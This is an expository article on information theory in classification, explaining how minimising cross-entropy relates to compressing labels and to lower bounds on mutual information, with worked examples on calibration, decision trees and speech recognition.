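# Mutual information between inputs and labels as the goal of a classifier, and its equivalence to compressing the labels

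## Entropy, code length and mutual information

In information theory, the goal of a classifier is to extract as much of the mutual information between inputs and labels as possible. This is equivalent to compressing the labels, which means writing them in as few bits as possible for a reader who already has the inputs. Blier and Ollivier (2018) make this claim in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, after measuring how far neural networks can compress the labels of standard image datasets.

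A classifier takes an input, such as a scan of a handwritten digit, and assigns it one of K fixed labels, here the digits 0 to 9. A probabilistic classifier gives every label a probability, written q(y|x) for label y and input x, and for each input the probabilities sum to one. A scan that might be a 4 or a 9 could get 0.6 for 4 and 0.38 for 9, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the other eight digits.

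Blier and Ollivier connect such probabilities with compression through a story. Alice has a list of inputs and their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. Alice must send him the labels, exactly and in order, as a string of zeros and ones, and she wants the string to be short. This resembles ordinary supervised learning, where inputs are often public and the labels are what people want to predict. Suppose both already have the same classifier (if Bob lacked it, Alice would have to send it too, which would make her message longer).

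Without a classifier, Alice can treat all K possible labels as equally likely and encode each label in log2 K bits. For ten digits that is 3.32 bits, so the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, take about 199,000 bits. To use fewer bits, she has to take into account that some digits are much more probable than others for a given scan.

### What an outcome of probability p costs

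A code can have only a few short codewords. If Alice and Bob agree that the single digit 0 stands for one label, no other codeword may begin with 0, or Bob could not tell where one label stops and the next starts. That codeword therefore uses up half of all possible strings. A codeword of two digits uses up a quarter, and one of m digits uses up a share of 2^(−m). The shares cannot add up to more than one. The average length is lowest when each label's share equals its probability p. Setting 2^(−m) = p gives m = −log2 p.

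Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, illustrated this with a source that emits the letter A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. His method is to list the letters from most to least probable, add up the probabilities of all the letters before each one, and write that sum as a binary fraction to −log2 p places, where p is the letter's own probability. The sums are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and the codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. This code averages 1.75 binary digits per letter, compared with 2 for a code whose codewords all have the same length.

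Most probabilities are not powers of one half, so −log2 p is seldom a whole number. Shannon therefore encoded a long block of symbols with one codeword, so that rounding adds at most one digit to the whole block. Blier and Ollivier encode the complete list of labels this way and ignore the rounding, which adds at most one bit in total. A single label can therefore have a code length such as 0.15 bits.

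The probability that determines the code length may depend on anything that Alice and Bob both know. Alkjash and Pace, in *Prediction = Compression [Transcript]*, a transcript of a 2020 talk, give the example of a three-letter language in which no letter ever follows itself. The obvious code (0, 10 and 11) uses 25 bits for their sample string. But if the three letters are placed at the corners of a triangle, every letter after the first is one step clockwise or anticlockwise from the one before, so one bit is enough to encode it. The preceding letter helps predict the next one, as the input helps Bob predict the label.

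Abram Demski objected at the same talk that only sequential prediction is equivalent to compression. A person holds many beliefs at once, which observations may settle in any order, and he argued that code length does not capture everything that makes such beliefs good. That seems right in general, but it barely affects Alice's case, because her list has an order and she sends every label on it.

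### Entropy and mutual information

Averaging the price −log2 p over all labels gives the *entropy*:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here p(y) is the true frequency of label y. Entropy is the average number of bits Alice needs per label if she and Bob know only how frequent each label is. It is zero when one label always occurs and reaches its maximum, log2 K, when all labels are equally frequent. Shannon showed that entropy is the only formula, up to a choice of unit, that meets three reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. One requirement is that splitting a choice into two successive choices should leave the total uncertainty unchanged. But he gave this result little weight and wrote that the "real justification" of his definitions would lie in their implications. The main implication is the coding theorem that no code can average fewer bits per symbol than the entropy,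 but codes on long blocks can come arbitrarily close to it.

Once Bob has an input x, the relevant probabilities are p(y|x), the frequencies of the labels among cases with that input. They have an entropy of their own, and its average over all inputs is the *conditional entropy*:

$$H(Y|X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y|x)$$

This is what Alice still has to send per label when she and Bob know the input and use it perfectly. It is never more than H(Y). The difference between the two is the *mutual information*:

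$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$$

In the story, mutual information is the most bits per label that the inputs can save Alice. It depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so it stays the same whether Alice has a good classifier, a poor one or none.

### A test that is right nine times in ten

Suppose the label is yes or no with equal probability, and the input is the result of a test that is correct 90% of the time for either label. Without the test result, each label takes one bit to encode, so H(Y) = 1.

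Among 1,000 cases, about 500 have a yes result, and in 450 of those the label is also yes. A yes result therefore gives the label yes a probability of 0.9, and a no result gives the label no the same. A label that agrees with the test now costs −log2 0.9 = 0.152 bits. A label that disagrees costs −log2 0.1 = 3.322 bits. On average:

$$H(Y|X) = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

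The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If Bob has the test results, Alice can send him 1,000 labels in about 469 bits.

She has to encode many labels together to approach 0.469 digits per label. If she tells Bob label by label whether to keep the test result or reverse it, each label takes a whole digit and she saves nothing. If she takes the labels in pairs, the test is right on both with probability 0.81, wrong on only the first with probability 0.09, wrong on only the second with probability 0.09, and wrong on both with probability 0.01. Shannon's four codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, assigned in that order, then average 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per label. Longer blocks bring the average down towards 0.469.

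Shannon proved a theorem about an almost identical arrangement, in which a noisy line garbles a message and an observer who sees both the original and the garbled copy sends corrections to the receiver over a second line. The second line needs a capacity equal to the conditional entropy of the original given the copy. Here the labels are the original, Bob's test results are the garbled copy, and Alice is the observer.

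A test that is right nine times in ten supplies less than nine tenths of a bit. Shannon gave a similar example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred. Subtracting the errors gives 990 bits a second, but the true rate is 919, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong and would need another 81 bits a second to find out. The same subtraction would give a rate of 500 bits a second for a line of pure noise, which conveys nothing but gets half its digits right by chance.

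### Wrong probabilities

So far Alice has used the true frequencies. In practice she has a classifier, whose probabilities q(y|x) may be off. Her cost is then the *cross-entropy*, or log loss, which over n labels is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(y_i|x_i)$$

Cross-entropy is the average code length of the labels that actually occurred, using the code lengths the classifier assigns. Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising it, so standard training already searches for a short code. Software usually takes natural logarithms, which give units called nats; one nat is 1.44 bits. Unlike H(Y|X) and I(X;Y), we can compute cross-entropy from a list of labels and a classifier without assuming that the data follow some true distribution.

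If the labels do follow a true distribution p, the average penalty for using q in its place is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits Alice needs per label when her code is designed for q but the outcomes follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose a classifier assigns probability 0.99 to whatever result the test gives, though the test is right only 90% of the time. Each label that agrees with the test then takes 0.014 bits, and each that disagrees takes 6.64. The cross-entropy is 0.677 bits per label, which is 0.208 more than the minimum of 0.469. The divergence is not symmetric. If the test were right 99% of the time and the classifier assigned 0.9, Alice would need only 0.103 extra bits per label.

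Mutual information is a divergence of this kind, between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), which would equal the joint distribution if inputs and labels were independent. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when inputs and labels are independent.

### Symmetry and evidence

Alice could send an input and its label together in either order, input first or label first, and the total cost H(X,Y) would be the same. Hence, as Shannon noted, the shared information has three equal forms:

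$$I(X;Y) = H(Y)-H(Y|X) = H(X)-H(X|Y) = H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$$

*Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example with two systems. One has eight equally likely states and takes 3 bits to identify, and the other has four and takes 2 bits. If their numbered states are always both odd or both even, identifying the pair takes 4 bits instead of 5, so the systems share one bit. Learning either system's state halves the number of possible states for the other, from eight to four or from four to two. Similarly, a photograph may have far more entropy than its label, but each reduces uncertainty about the other by the same number of bits, which is at most the label's entropy, H(Y).

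One variable is evidence about another if learning its value changes the probabilities of the other. Yudkowsky's main point is that "where there is no mutual information, there is no Bayesian evidence". The converse also holds, because if learning one variable never changes the probabilities of the other, their joint distribution is the product of the separate ones and the mutual information is zero. A classifier can therefore do better than guessing from the label frequencies only if its inputs share information with the labels.

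Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when some values of one variable are strong evidence about the other. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a variable Z takes its first value with probability 3/8, and a second variable Y has four possible values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Seeing the second value of Y raises the probability of Z's first value from 3/8 to 1/2, and seeing the third lowers it to 1/8. The other two values leave it at 3/8. Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the mutual information, which is about 0.04 bits. So Y is evidence about Z, sometimes fairly strong evidence, but knowing Y shortens the code for Z very little on average. The second value of Y even makes Z harder to guess, raising its entropy from 0.954 bits to 1 bit, although the entropy of Z averaged over all values of Y can never exceed its original entropy.

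### Processing cannot add information

Classifiers transform their inputs before they predict anything: they crop images, compute features and pass numbers through layer after layer. The *data processing inequality* limits what this can achieve. If Z is any function of X, then

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The reason is short. Bob, who has X, can compute Z for himself, so whatever saving Z makes possible was already open to him. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) turns this into a proof by splitting the information that X and Z jointly carry about the label in two ways:

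$$I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)$$

I(Z;Y|X) is the information Z adds about the label once Bob has X, and it is zero. The last term is the information X adds once Bob has Z. It cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The two sides are equal when Z preserves everything in X that bears on the label, so that p(y|z) = p(y|x). Statisticians call such a Z a sufficient statistic.

The theorem also covers processing that adds noise, provided the noise is independent of the label. Suppose a clerk copies the results of the nine-in-ten test and gets one in ten wrong at random. The copy agrees with the label when the test and the clerk are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The mutual information falls from 0.531 bits to 0.320, and no further processing of the copy alone can recover the difference.

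Processing can still make a computation tractable or reduce the effect of noise in the observations, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) points out. It makes the input easier to use, which Bob may well need if the raw input is a million pixels.

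## Why predicting, compressing labels and extracting information coincide

Alice encodes her labels with a classifier's probabilities q(y|x), while the labels actually occur with probabilities p(y|x). A label y with input x costs her −log2 q(y|x) bits. Multiplying and dividing by p(y|x) inside the logarithm splits that cost in two:

$$-\log_2 q(y|x) = -\log_2 p(y|x) + \log_2\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

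Now average both sides over fresh cases. The left side becomes the classifier's cross-entropy, and −log2 p(y|x) averages to the conditional entropy H(Y|X). For any one input, the logarithm of the ratio averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's. Averaging that over inputs as well, which the symbol E_x stands for, gives

$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y|X) + E_x\big[D(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x))\big]$$

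Without the inputs Alice would pay H(Y) per label. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) gives the bits she saves:

$$H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy} = I(X;Y) - E_x\big[D(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x))\big]$$

So a classifier saves the mutual information minus the average divergence of its probabilities from the true ones. For example, when the test is right nine times in ten, a classifier that gives its result a probability of 0.99 saves 0.531 − 0.208 = 0.323 bits per label.

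Training changes q but not H(Y) or I(X;Y). If one classifier's cross-entropy is 0.1 bits lower than another's, its code is 0.1 bits per label shorter and saves 0.1 bits more per label. So in any collection of classifiers, one that is best by any of these three measures is best by all of them, even if none of the classifiers gives the true probabilities. If one does, it is the best, and Alice saves all of I(X;Y) by using it.

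### A lower bound on mutual information

The divergence is never negative, so the bits saved are a lower bound on the mutual information I(X;Y). We can estimate this bound without knowing p(y|x).

The bound is due to Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, who had a different problem in mind. They wanted to design an encoder that sends as much information as possible through a noisy channel, but they could seldom compute the mutual information between what went in and what came out. So they added a decoder, which looks at the output and assigns probabilities to the possible sources. If s is the source and r the received signal, then for any decoder q(s|r)

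$$I(r;s) \ge H(s) + E\big[\log_2 q(s|r)\big]$$

with equality when q(s|r) is the true conditional distribution. Their algorithm improves the encoder and the decoder in turn, each time raising the right-hand side. A classifier is the decoder in this scheme, with the label as the source and the input as the received signal. The encoder is whatever process in the world produced the input, and the classifier has no control over it.

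One of Barber and Agakov's examples is close to ordinary classification. Several mobile phones simultaneously send one bit each to a base station, which has to recover all the bits from the noisy sum of the signals. With M phones and equally likely bits, H(s) is exactly M bits, so the bound depends only on how much probability the decoder gives to the bits the phones sent. They used this bound to compare two decoders over many random sets of signals, and left a few poor results off their graph because the bound was negative. A negative lower bound on mutual information is true but useless, and it means that the decoder's probabilities were worse than if it had ignored the signal.

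Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, write the bound as an exact equation by keeping the divergence. They also point out that computing the bound's value requires the entropy of the variable that the decoder recovers. If that variable is an image, its entropy is usually unknown, and the bound can only be used to rank different signals by how much they reveal about the image. The entropy of class labels is much easier to estimate, because there are few classes and we can count how often each occurs. The proof in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) deals with this easier case, going from input to label.

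Blier and Ollivier derive the same inequality from coding. No code for the labels can average fewer than H(Y|X) bits, so no code, with or without a neural network, can save more than the mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X). They conclude that successful compression of the labels is "a direct estimation of the mutual information". This estimate is a lower bound, and the gap can't be measured from the data alone because that would require the true probabilities.

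They also describe mutual information as the limit on what a code can gain over the uniform code, which uses log2 K bits for each of K labels. That holds only if the labels are equally frequent. Suppose 90% of yes/no labels are yes and the inputs are irrelevant. The uniform code uses 1 bit per label and a code based on the frequencies uses 0.469, a gain of 0.531 bits even though the mutual information is zero. The mistake would hardly matter for standard image datasets, whose classes are about equally common, but in general the gain has to be measured against H(Y) instead of log2 K.

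In *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy*, Qin, Kim and Gedeon (2019) checked how close the bound comes to the true value. They drew points from five overlapping Gaussian clusters and used the cluster as the label, so they could compute the mutual information from the known densities. For one-dimensional points it was about 1.49 bits, and a trained network's estimate was 1.43. For ten-dimensional points the figures were 2.31 and 2.22. The estimate was slightly low on all four of their datasets with equally common labels, as expected of a lower bound. These are easy problems for a network, though, and the gap could be much larger on real images.

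### Four classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose four classifiers all predict whatever the nine-in-ten test indicates, so each is right on 90% of cases. They differ only in their confidence, the probability they assign to that prediction.

| Confidence | Cost when right (bits) | Cost when wrong (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits) | Bits saved per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.522 | 0.478 |
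| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 13.288 | 1.329 | −0.329 |

The classifier with confidence 0.9 saves all the available information. The cautious one, at 0.8, loses 0.053 bits of it. An overconfident classifier loses far more, because its extra confidence adds many bits to each wrong prediction and saves almost no more on each right one. Raising the confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999 saves about 0.014 bits on a right prediction but adds 6.6 bits to a wrong one.

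The saving disappears at a confidence of about 0.999. Above that, Alice would do better to send each label in one bit without the classifier. A classifier with a confidence of exactly 1 gives probability zero to some labels that occur, so no finite code can send them.

### Calibration

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For example, among the cases where it gives yes a probability of 0.9, 90% should have the label yes. Only the classifier with confidence 0.9 is calibrated.

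Engineers often repair calibration after training, usually by temperature scaling, which raises all the probabilities to a common power and rescales them to sum to one. They choose the power that gives the lowest cross-entropy on cases held back from training. For the classifier that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9999, this power is about 0.24, which turns 0.9999 into 0.9 and 0.0001 into 0.1. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but a loss of 0.329 bits becomes a saving of 0.531 bits.

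A classifier trained by cross-entropy can still be miscalibrated. Cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, but training minimises it on the training labels. Once a network gets nearly all of those right, it can lower its training loss further by becoming more confident, while its error rate on new cases stays the same. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in 2017 found the deep networks of the time were often badly overconfident. Models that pass only once over a very large dataset tend to be better calibrated, but fine-tuning them for a particular task, with several passes over less data, often makes their calibration worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adds that training language models on people's preferences can also change their confidence substantially.

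Berta and colleagues split cross-entropy into calibration error, the part that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, the rest. They tracked both while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the two reached their minimums at different times. Stopping when total cross-entropy on held-back data is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimises neither. They propose stopping when refinement error is lowest and then repairing the calibration, which gave lower cross-entropy on test data across several kinds of model and data. So even someone who cares only about code length may do better by not minimising raw cross-entropy at every stage of training.

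### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still save no bits. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that is in effect the nine-in-ten test with a classifier that ignores the test and always answers 0.5. This classifier saves nothing, but it is perfectly calibrated because half the labels are yes.

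They account for the loss with a finer version of the identity. Let S be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for an input. Cross-entropy then has three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = E\big[D(p(\cdot|S)\,\|\,S)\big] + I(X;Y|S) + H(Y|X)$$

The divergence in this equation measures miscalibration, because p(·|S) is how often each label really occurs when the classifier gives the probabilities S. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|S) is what the input could still reveal about the label to someone who has already seen S. Subtracting everything from H(Y) gives a short formula for the saving:

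$$\text{bits saved} = I(S;Y) - E\big[D(p(\cdot|S)\,\|\,S)\big]$$

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives a formula of this form for a wide class of scoring rules. In weather forecasting and statistics, I(S;Y) would be called resolution or sharpness. Recalibration can remove the miscalibration, but it only transforms S, so it cannot restore information that S has lost. For example, if S is always 0.5, recalibrating it gives another constant.

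Most classifiers also have intermediate stages, such as the hidden layers of a neural network. Let f(X) be such a representation, from which the classifier computes S. Then, by the data processing inequality,

$$\text{bits saved} \le I(S;Y) \le I(f(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

No learner can change I(X;Y), and raising it requires better inputs, such as the results of a more accurate test. The learner does affect the information a representation retains, I(f(X);Y), and the bits the finished classifier saves, and these two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose a hidden layer keeps the test result, but the output layer gives probability 0.9 to the label opposite to that result. The representation retains 0.531 bits, and so does S, but the classifier has a cross-entropy of 3.005 bits and loses 2.005 bits per label, all through miscalibration. Swapping the two outputs would recover the full saving.

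If the output layer instead ignored the hidden layer and always produced 0.5, the representation would still retain 0.531 bits, while S would retain none. A low cross-entropy is therefore good evidence that a representation holds information about the label, but a high one is weak evidence that it doesn't. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) similarly argues that cross-entropy is a better proxy for the information in a classifier's output than for the information in its representation.

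Training a classifier does not change the mutual information between inputs and labels, because the inputs and labels stay the same. It raises the lower bound on that information. Research papers do not always make this distinction. Qin and colleagues, for instance, write that training with cross-entropy maximises the mutual information between inputs and labels. Similarly, saying that a classifier's goal is to "extract" mutual information makes sense only if extracting means saving bits.

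### What the equivalence depends on

The derivation works only if we measure prediction by log loss, average over fresh cases from the same distribution, treat H(Y) as a constant, and assume that Bob already has the classifier.

*Log loss.* Other losses can rank imperfect classifiers differently, even if they are also lowest at the true probabilities. The Brier score is an example. It sums the squared differences between each label's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. On the nine-in-ten test, always answering 0.5 scores 0.5, while the classifier with confidence 0.9999 scores 0.2. Lower is better, so the overconfident classifier has the better Brier score, although it makes Alice's message longer.

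In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) argue that log loss is the right way to measure how much an input helps predict the label. They define the benefit of an input as how much it reduces the lowest achievable average loss, and require that merging labels the input cannot help tell apart does not increase this benefit. They prove that, with three or more labels, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

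Adding random detail to the labels can change how valuable a test looks under the Brier score. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin for each yes label and marks it "yes-a" or "yes-b". The test doesn't help predict the coin, so its value should stay the same. The mutual information between the test and the labels is 0.531 bits with or without the marks. But using the test improves the best achievable Brier score by 0.24 with the marks and 0.32 without them, so erasing the marks makes the test look more valuable.

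The argument has less force with only two labels, because many other losses, including the Brier score, also meet the requirement. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review, reports a weaker result for that case, which is that minimising log loss also minimises an upper bound on any other loss that is smooth, convex and lowest at the true probabilities. Neither result shows that log loss matches what a particular user cares about, such as a hospital for which a missed disease is far worse than a false alarm.

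The cross-entropy has to be measured on fresh data from the same distribution, because a classifier can memorise its training labels and give each of them a probability close to 1. Its cross-entropy on those labels is then close to zero, so it seems to save H(Y) bits per label, even if the labels were coin flips that share no information with the inputs. Blier and Ollivier cite experiments in which neural networks trained to classify images learned random training labels with 100% accuracy. On fresh coin flips, such a classifier would save nothing and would probably need many more than H(Y) bits per label.

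A classifier can also lose bits when new cases come from a different distribution. Suppose a clinic adopts the classifier with confidence 0.9, but the test is right only 70% of the time on its patients. The test results still carry 0.119 bits of information about each label. However, the classifier's cross-entropy rises to 1.103 bits, 0.103 more than the 1 bit per label needed without it, because its confidence was perfectly calibrated for the old patients but is too high for the new ones.

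*Semantic Communication with Memory* (Xie, Qin and Li, 2023) uses the lower bound for a system that answers questions over a noisy radio link. Its step from cross-entropy to mutual information relies on the entropy of the answers, H(Y), being constant. If a learner could also choose the labels, it could give every case the same one, which would reduce cross-entropy to zero but would also reduce H(Y) and the mutual information to zero.

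For the same reason, cross-entropies from different tasks are hard to compare. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, the labels take only 0.081 bits each to encode without any inputs, so a cross-entropy of 0.08 bits saves almost nothing. Labels for ten equally common digits take 3.32 bits each without inputs, so a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits saves 2.82 bits per label.

Using the wrong constant for H(Y) can push the estimate above the true value. When Qin and colleagues made some of their five clusters more common than others, an ordinary network's estimate for one-dimensional points was 1.60 bits, against a true value of 1.47. Their formula for ordinary networks subtracts the cross-entropy from log2 5, which is 2.32 bits, but the unequal labels have an entropy of only 2.15. This 0.17-bit difference probably caused the overestimate. They fixed the problem by building the label frequencies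 into the network's output, after which all their estimates fell below the true values. Subtracting the cross-entropy from the actual H(Y) would also work.

If Bob doesn't already have the classifier, Alice must send it too, which can take more bits than she saves by using it. In the extreme case, the classifier has memorised its training labels, so sending it means sending the labels.

### Labels without a true distribution

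All of this assumes that inputs and labels follow some joint distribution p. Blier and Ollivier note that the idea survives without one if *Kolmogorov complexity* takes the place of entropy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(y) of a string y is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints y and then stops. The conditional version K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read x. If y is now the whole list of labels and x the whole list of inputs, the information in the inputs about the labels is

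$$K(y) - K(y|x)$$

The definition depends only slightly on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain why with LISP and Java. A LISP program can contain a translator for Java, so the shortest LISP program for any string is longer than the shortest Java program by at most a fixed amount. The same holds in reverse, and the fixed amount hardly matters for long strings.

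Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single list of labels, whereas entropy is an average over everything a source might produce. But the two agree closely when the labels come from a simple source. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a source's output is at least the source's entropy, and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution plus a constant. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the corresponding result for mutual information. For 1,000 labels and results from the nine-in-ten test, K(y) would typically be about 1,000 bits and K(y|x) about 469, plus a short program, so the difference is again about 531 bits. The symmetry of mutual information also carries over, but only up to an error that grows logarithmically, according to *Information Distance* (2010).

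The two versions can also give very different results. Suppose the labels are the first million binary digits of pi, and each input is a picture of the matching digit. Zeros and ones are about equally common, so H(Y) is about 1 bit per label, and a classifier that reads the pictures perfectly saves about a million bits. But a short program can calculate pi, and specifying how many digits to print takes only about 30 bits more. So K(y) is tiny, and the pictures contain almost no information about the labels in Kolmogorov's sense, because Bob could have produced the labels without them.

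With K(y|x), we also no longer need to assume that Bob already has the classifier. A program that uses a classifier to print the labels has to contain that classifier, so the program's length includes the classifier's length.

No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Compressing a string gives an upper bound on its K, but a shorter program may exist. A compressor can therefore bound K(y|x) from above, as any classifier does for H(Y|X). To show that the inputs carry information about the labels, we also need a lower bound on K(y), which compression cannot provide.

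Knowing how the labels were generated can settle whether they can be compressed further. Blier and Ollivier prove that if 60,000 labels are drawn at random from ten equally likely classes, the chance is less than one in a thousand that any program, even one that reads the inputs, can beat the uniform code's 199,316 bits by more than 11 bits. But the proof assumes a known distribution for the labels, which the Kolmogorov version was supposed to avoid.

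## Learning methods that maximise mutual information explicitly

Training a classifier with cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and labels. Some methods have mutual information as their explicit objective. Several of these are equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, while others use the mutual information between a different pair of variables, such as the inputs and the classifier's own predictions.

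### Decision trees

A decision tree splits cases by one attribute at a time until each case reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. Quinlan's ID3 algorithm splits on the attribute with the largest *information gain*, which is the mutual information between that attribute and the label, computed from frequencies in the training data. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, counts ID3 among the earliest uses of mutual information to build trees.

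Quinlan's standard example is a table of 14 days, 9 of them labelled yes and 5 no (say, for whether the weather was good enough for tennis). The labels have an entropy of 0.940 bits. One attribute is the outlook:

| Outlook | Yes | No | Entropy of the labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

Ten of the 14 days are in groups that still have an entropy of 0.971 bits, and the other four are in a group with none, so the average is 0.694 bits and the gain is about 0.247. The gain is 0.152 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so the tree splits on outlook first. The algorithm then repeats the calculation within each group. Humidity separates the sunny days perfectly, wind separates the rainy ones, and the overcast days need no further split.

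If each leaf predicts the label frequencies of its own training cases, the cross-entropy on the training table equals the label entropy that remains after the splits. So the split with the largest gain also has the lowest training cross-entropy, and ID3 minimises cross-entropy one split at a time. Choosing splits one at a time can miss information that only a combination of attributes carries. Suppose the label is yes when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone has a gain of zero, though together they determine the label.

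Information gain overstates how useful attributes with many values are. If the table also listed the date, each of the 14 days would form its own group with a single label. No entropy would remain, so the date would have the largest possible gain, 0.940 bits, but it would not help predict the label of a fifteenth day. The gain is too high because the algorithm estimates the label frequencies in each group from the same few cases on which it measures the entropy.

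Milder versions of this problem affect every attribute. For an attribute with v values that has nothing to do with K possible labels, the average gain on n cases is roughly

$$\frac{(v-1)(K-1)}{2n\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With 14 days and two labels, this is about 0.05 bits for a two-valued attribute and 0.10 for a three-valued one. So a coin toss would typically do as well as wind does in Quinlan's table, and temperature does worse than a random three-valued attribute typically would.

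To counter this, Quinlan divided the gain by the attribute's own entropy, which is large for attributes with many values. The date's score falls to 0.940/3.807 = 0.247 and outlook's to 0.247/1.577 = 0.156, so the date still wins in this small table. Measuring the gain on new days would show that the date doesn't help predict new labels, and so would subtracting the bits needed to describe a fourteen-way split.

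### Speech recognition and softmax

For decades most speech recognisers used *hidden Markov models*, which treat a word w as a sequence of hidden states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. The model for w therefore gives a probability p(x|w) to any recording x. The recogniser multiplies this by the word's prior probability P(w) and picks the word with the largest product.

Engineers usually trained these models by maximum likelihood, which means making the recordings of each word as probable as possible under that word's model. The recordings of other words play no part. In 1986 Bahl et al. instead chose the parameters to maximise the mutual information between the sounds and the words. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition* (2000), write the criterion as a sum over training recordings:

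$$\sum_r \log\frac{p(x_r|w_r)\,P(w_r)}{\sum_w p(x_r|w)\,P(w)}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the fraction is the probability that the models assign to the correct words given the recording. So if the prior probabilities stay fixed, maximum mutual information training is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

Maximising mutual information and maximising likelihood can favour different changes to a model. Suppose "bat" and "pat" are equally common, and a recording of "bat" has probability 0.010 under the model for "bat" and 0.008 under the model for "pat". The correct word then has a probability of 0.556 given the recording, and encoding it takes 0.85 bits. Raising both likelihoods to 0.012 makes the recording more probable under the correct model, but encoding the word then takes 1 bit because the two words are equally probable. Lowering them to 0.006 and 0.001 makes the recording less probable under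 the correct model, but encoding the word takes only 0.22 bits. On this recording, maximum likelihood therefore favours the first change and maximum mutual information the second.

The difference comes from splitting the logarithm of the joint probability that the models give to recording and word, where q stands for the models' probabilities:

$$\log\big[p(x|w)P(w)\big] = \log q(w|x) + \log q(x)$$

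Maximum likelihood rewards both terms on the right, but only the first helps to tell words apart; the second measures how well the model describes the sounds. Woodland and Povey note that maximum likelihood would be the best method, under certain conditions, if speech really came from a hidden Markov model of the assumed form. It doesn't, so a model fitted this way may describe the sounds well but separate the words badly.

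Woodland and Povey applied the criterion to as much as 265 hours of telephone conversations. The denominator sums over every possible word sequence, which is too many to compute, so they approximated it with a graph of plausible alternatives for each recording. On a 1998 test set, the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 45.6% to 42.9%.

The gains were much larger on the training data than on the test data. With 68 hours of speech, errors fell from 27.4% to 21.2% on a sample of the training recordings, but only from 46.5% to 44.6% on the 1998 test set. In one experiment with 18 hours, test errors fell from 50.6% to 49.9% after two rounds of training, then rose to 50.9% after four, which was worse than with maximum likelihood. Like information gain, the criterion measures information on the training cases, and a flexible model can raise it without learning much about new cases.

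Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1989), made the connection with neural networks. A network's raw outputs can be any numbers, so he proposed turning them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$q(y|x) = \frac{e^{n_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{n_{y'}}}$$

Here n_y is the raw output for label y. He called this function *softmax* because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value. He also replaced the usual squared-error score with the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Bahl's criterion is the sum of these logarithms minus a term for the prior probabilities of the labels. Bridle pointed out that if the prior term is fixed, the two criteria have the same maximum. This holds even if some labels are more common than others.

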